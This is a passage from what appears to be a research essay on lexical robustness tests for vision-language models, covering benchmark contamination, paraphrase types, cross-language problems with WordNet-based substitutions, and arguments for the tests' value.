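A model can pass a lexical test because it has learned how "dog" relates to "animal", or because it was trained on questions of the same form. LXMERT reached human-level consistency on CARETS after training on questions from the same templates, so either explanation could account for its result. Asadi and colleagues found that merely mentioning a benchmark's name raised models' accuracy when they were given no images, which suggests that the models had learned patterns typical of that benchmark.

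An auditor can reduce the advantage a model gets from familiar questions by keeping some nouns and question forms out of any set available for training. If a model has practised "Is there a dog?" and "Is there an animal?", a better test is to show it a picture of a bus and ask "Do you see any vehicles?" Published pairs make a test easy to repeat, but developers may later train on them, deliberately or not. A program can use a lexical resource to generate replacements from new photographs.

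Results from simple templates may also be too favourable. Lee scored paraphrases that only add a phrase separately from harder ones that change the grammar or some words. For EVA02-CLIP, the harder paraphrases changed the score more than twice as much as the simpler ones (0.009 against 0.004). They changed it only 3% more for CLIP ViT-L/14, and slightly less for the SigLIP encoders.

Changes to a caption can also interact. When a paraphrase accompanied the false word, CLIP ViT-B/16 preferred the original caption 74.7% of the time, down 12 points from its rate with the false word alone. Adding the paraphrase did not affect EVA02-CLIP. A test that changes only one word would miss this weakness in CLIP ViT-B/16.

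### Do one-word changes predict failures in real use?

Sadanandan and Behzadan's results suggest that synonym tests may underestimate how often rewording a question changes a model's answer. Across their models, synonyms changed 6% to 8% of answers, and changes in sentence structure changed 10% to 15%. Changes in framing, such as "Is there any sign of X?" instead of "Is there X?", changed 25% to 35%. A framework that replaces only nouns, verbs and adjectives would never produce questions reframed in this way.

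GPT-4 wrote these paraphrases, so they are not a sample of how doctors phrase questions either. To find out whether a lexical test predicts failures in use, researchers would need several models' scores on the test and their error rates on real users' questions. If the models ranked in a similar order on both, the test would be useful for choosing between them even if it underestimated how often they fail in use.

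Rosenfeld and colleagues found that answers that stay the same when a question is paraphrased are more often correct. But their paraphrases changed whole sentences, and if only synonyms are swapped, a stable answer might be a weaker sign of correctness.

### Languages other than English

Princeton's WordNet and Open English Wordnet cover English, so their results may not hold for the same model in another language. Translating the procedure is not enough. In English, an auditor can replace "horse" with "zebra" in "Is the horse asleep?" and change nothing else. In Spanish, "¿Está dormido el caballo?" becomes "¿Está dormida la cebra?", with three words changed instead of one, because the article and adjective must agree with the noun. The different endings could affect the model independently of the animal.

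A control that works in one language can also fail in another. Zheng and colleagues found that models handle English text fairly well even when it is split into tokens in unusual ways. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (Ghosh and Jyothi, 2026) reports that this robustness varies systematically with the language. Turkish builds long words from many endings, and *TokSuite* describes how changing a single sound can change how the whole word is split. When a new word changes a model's answer, an auditor therefore has more reason to suspect the splitting in Turkish than in English.

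### The case for the test

Defenders of lexical tests can accept all these limits and still argue that the tests find faults that average accuracy hides. The driving experiments by de Curtò and colleagues show how misleading an average can be. Four of six local models crashed in only one of twelve simulated drives. One of the models that rarely crashed, Qwen3.5-9B, chose to slow down in 308 of 310 decisions. When the researchers mirrored the scene, so that "left" and "right" should have swapped, no model swapped them correctly more than 13.4% of the time. A simple program that measured distances in the same images swapped them correctly every time, so the images contained the necessary information.

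Named categories also help to locate a model's weaknesses. White and Arase found a small average loss for very rare words, but the effect varied widely between kinds of grammar. When they asked the models directly whether sentences were acceptable, accuracy on word endings rose by 0.4 points at the median, while accuracy on contrasts that involve both grammar and meaning fell by 4.9. WordNet's relations allow a similar breakdown for questions about pictures. A developer who learns that a model is stable with synonyms but fails on broader terms knows what to examine next, which a two-point fall in overall accuracy would not show.

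The test is also cheap enough for a developer to repeat on every new version of a model. A sudden rise in failures on one relation is worth investigating even if some of the questions are invalid, since earlier runs included the same invalid questions. The developer can then use the expensive human checks on the relations with the highest failure rates. Some of those rates will be high partly by chance, so the developer should confirm them on a new batch of pairs before trying to fix the model.
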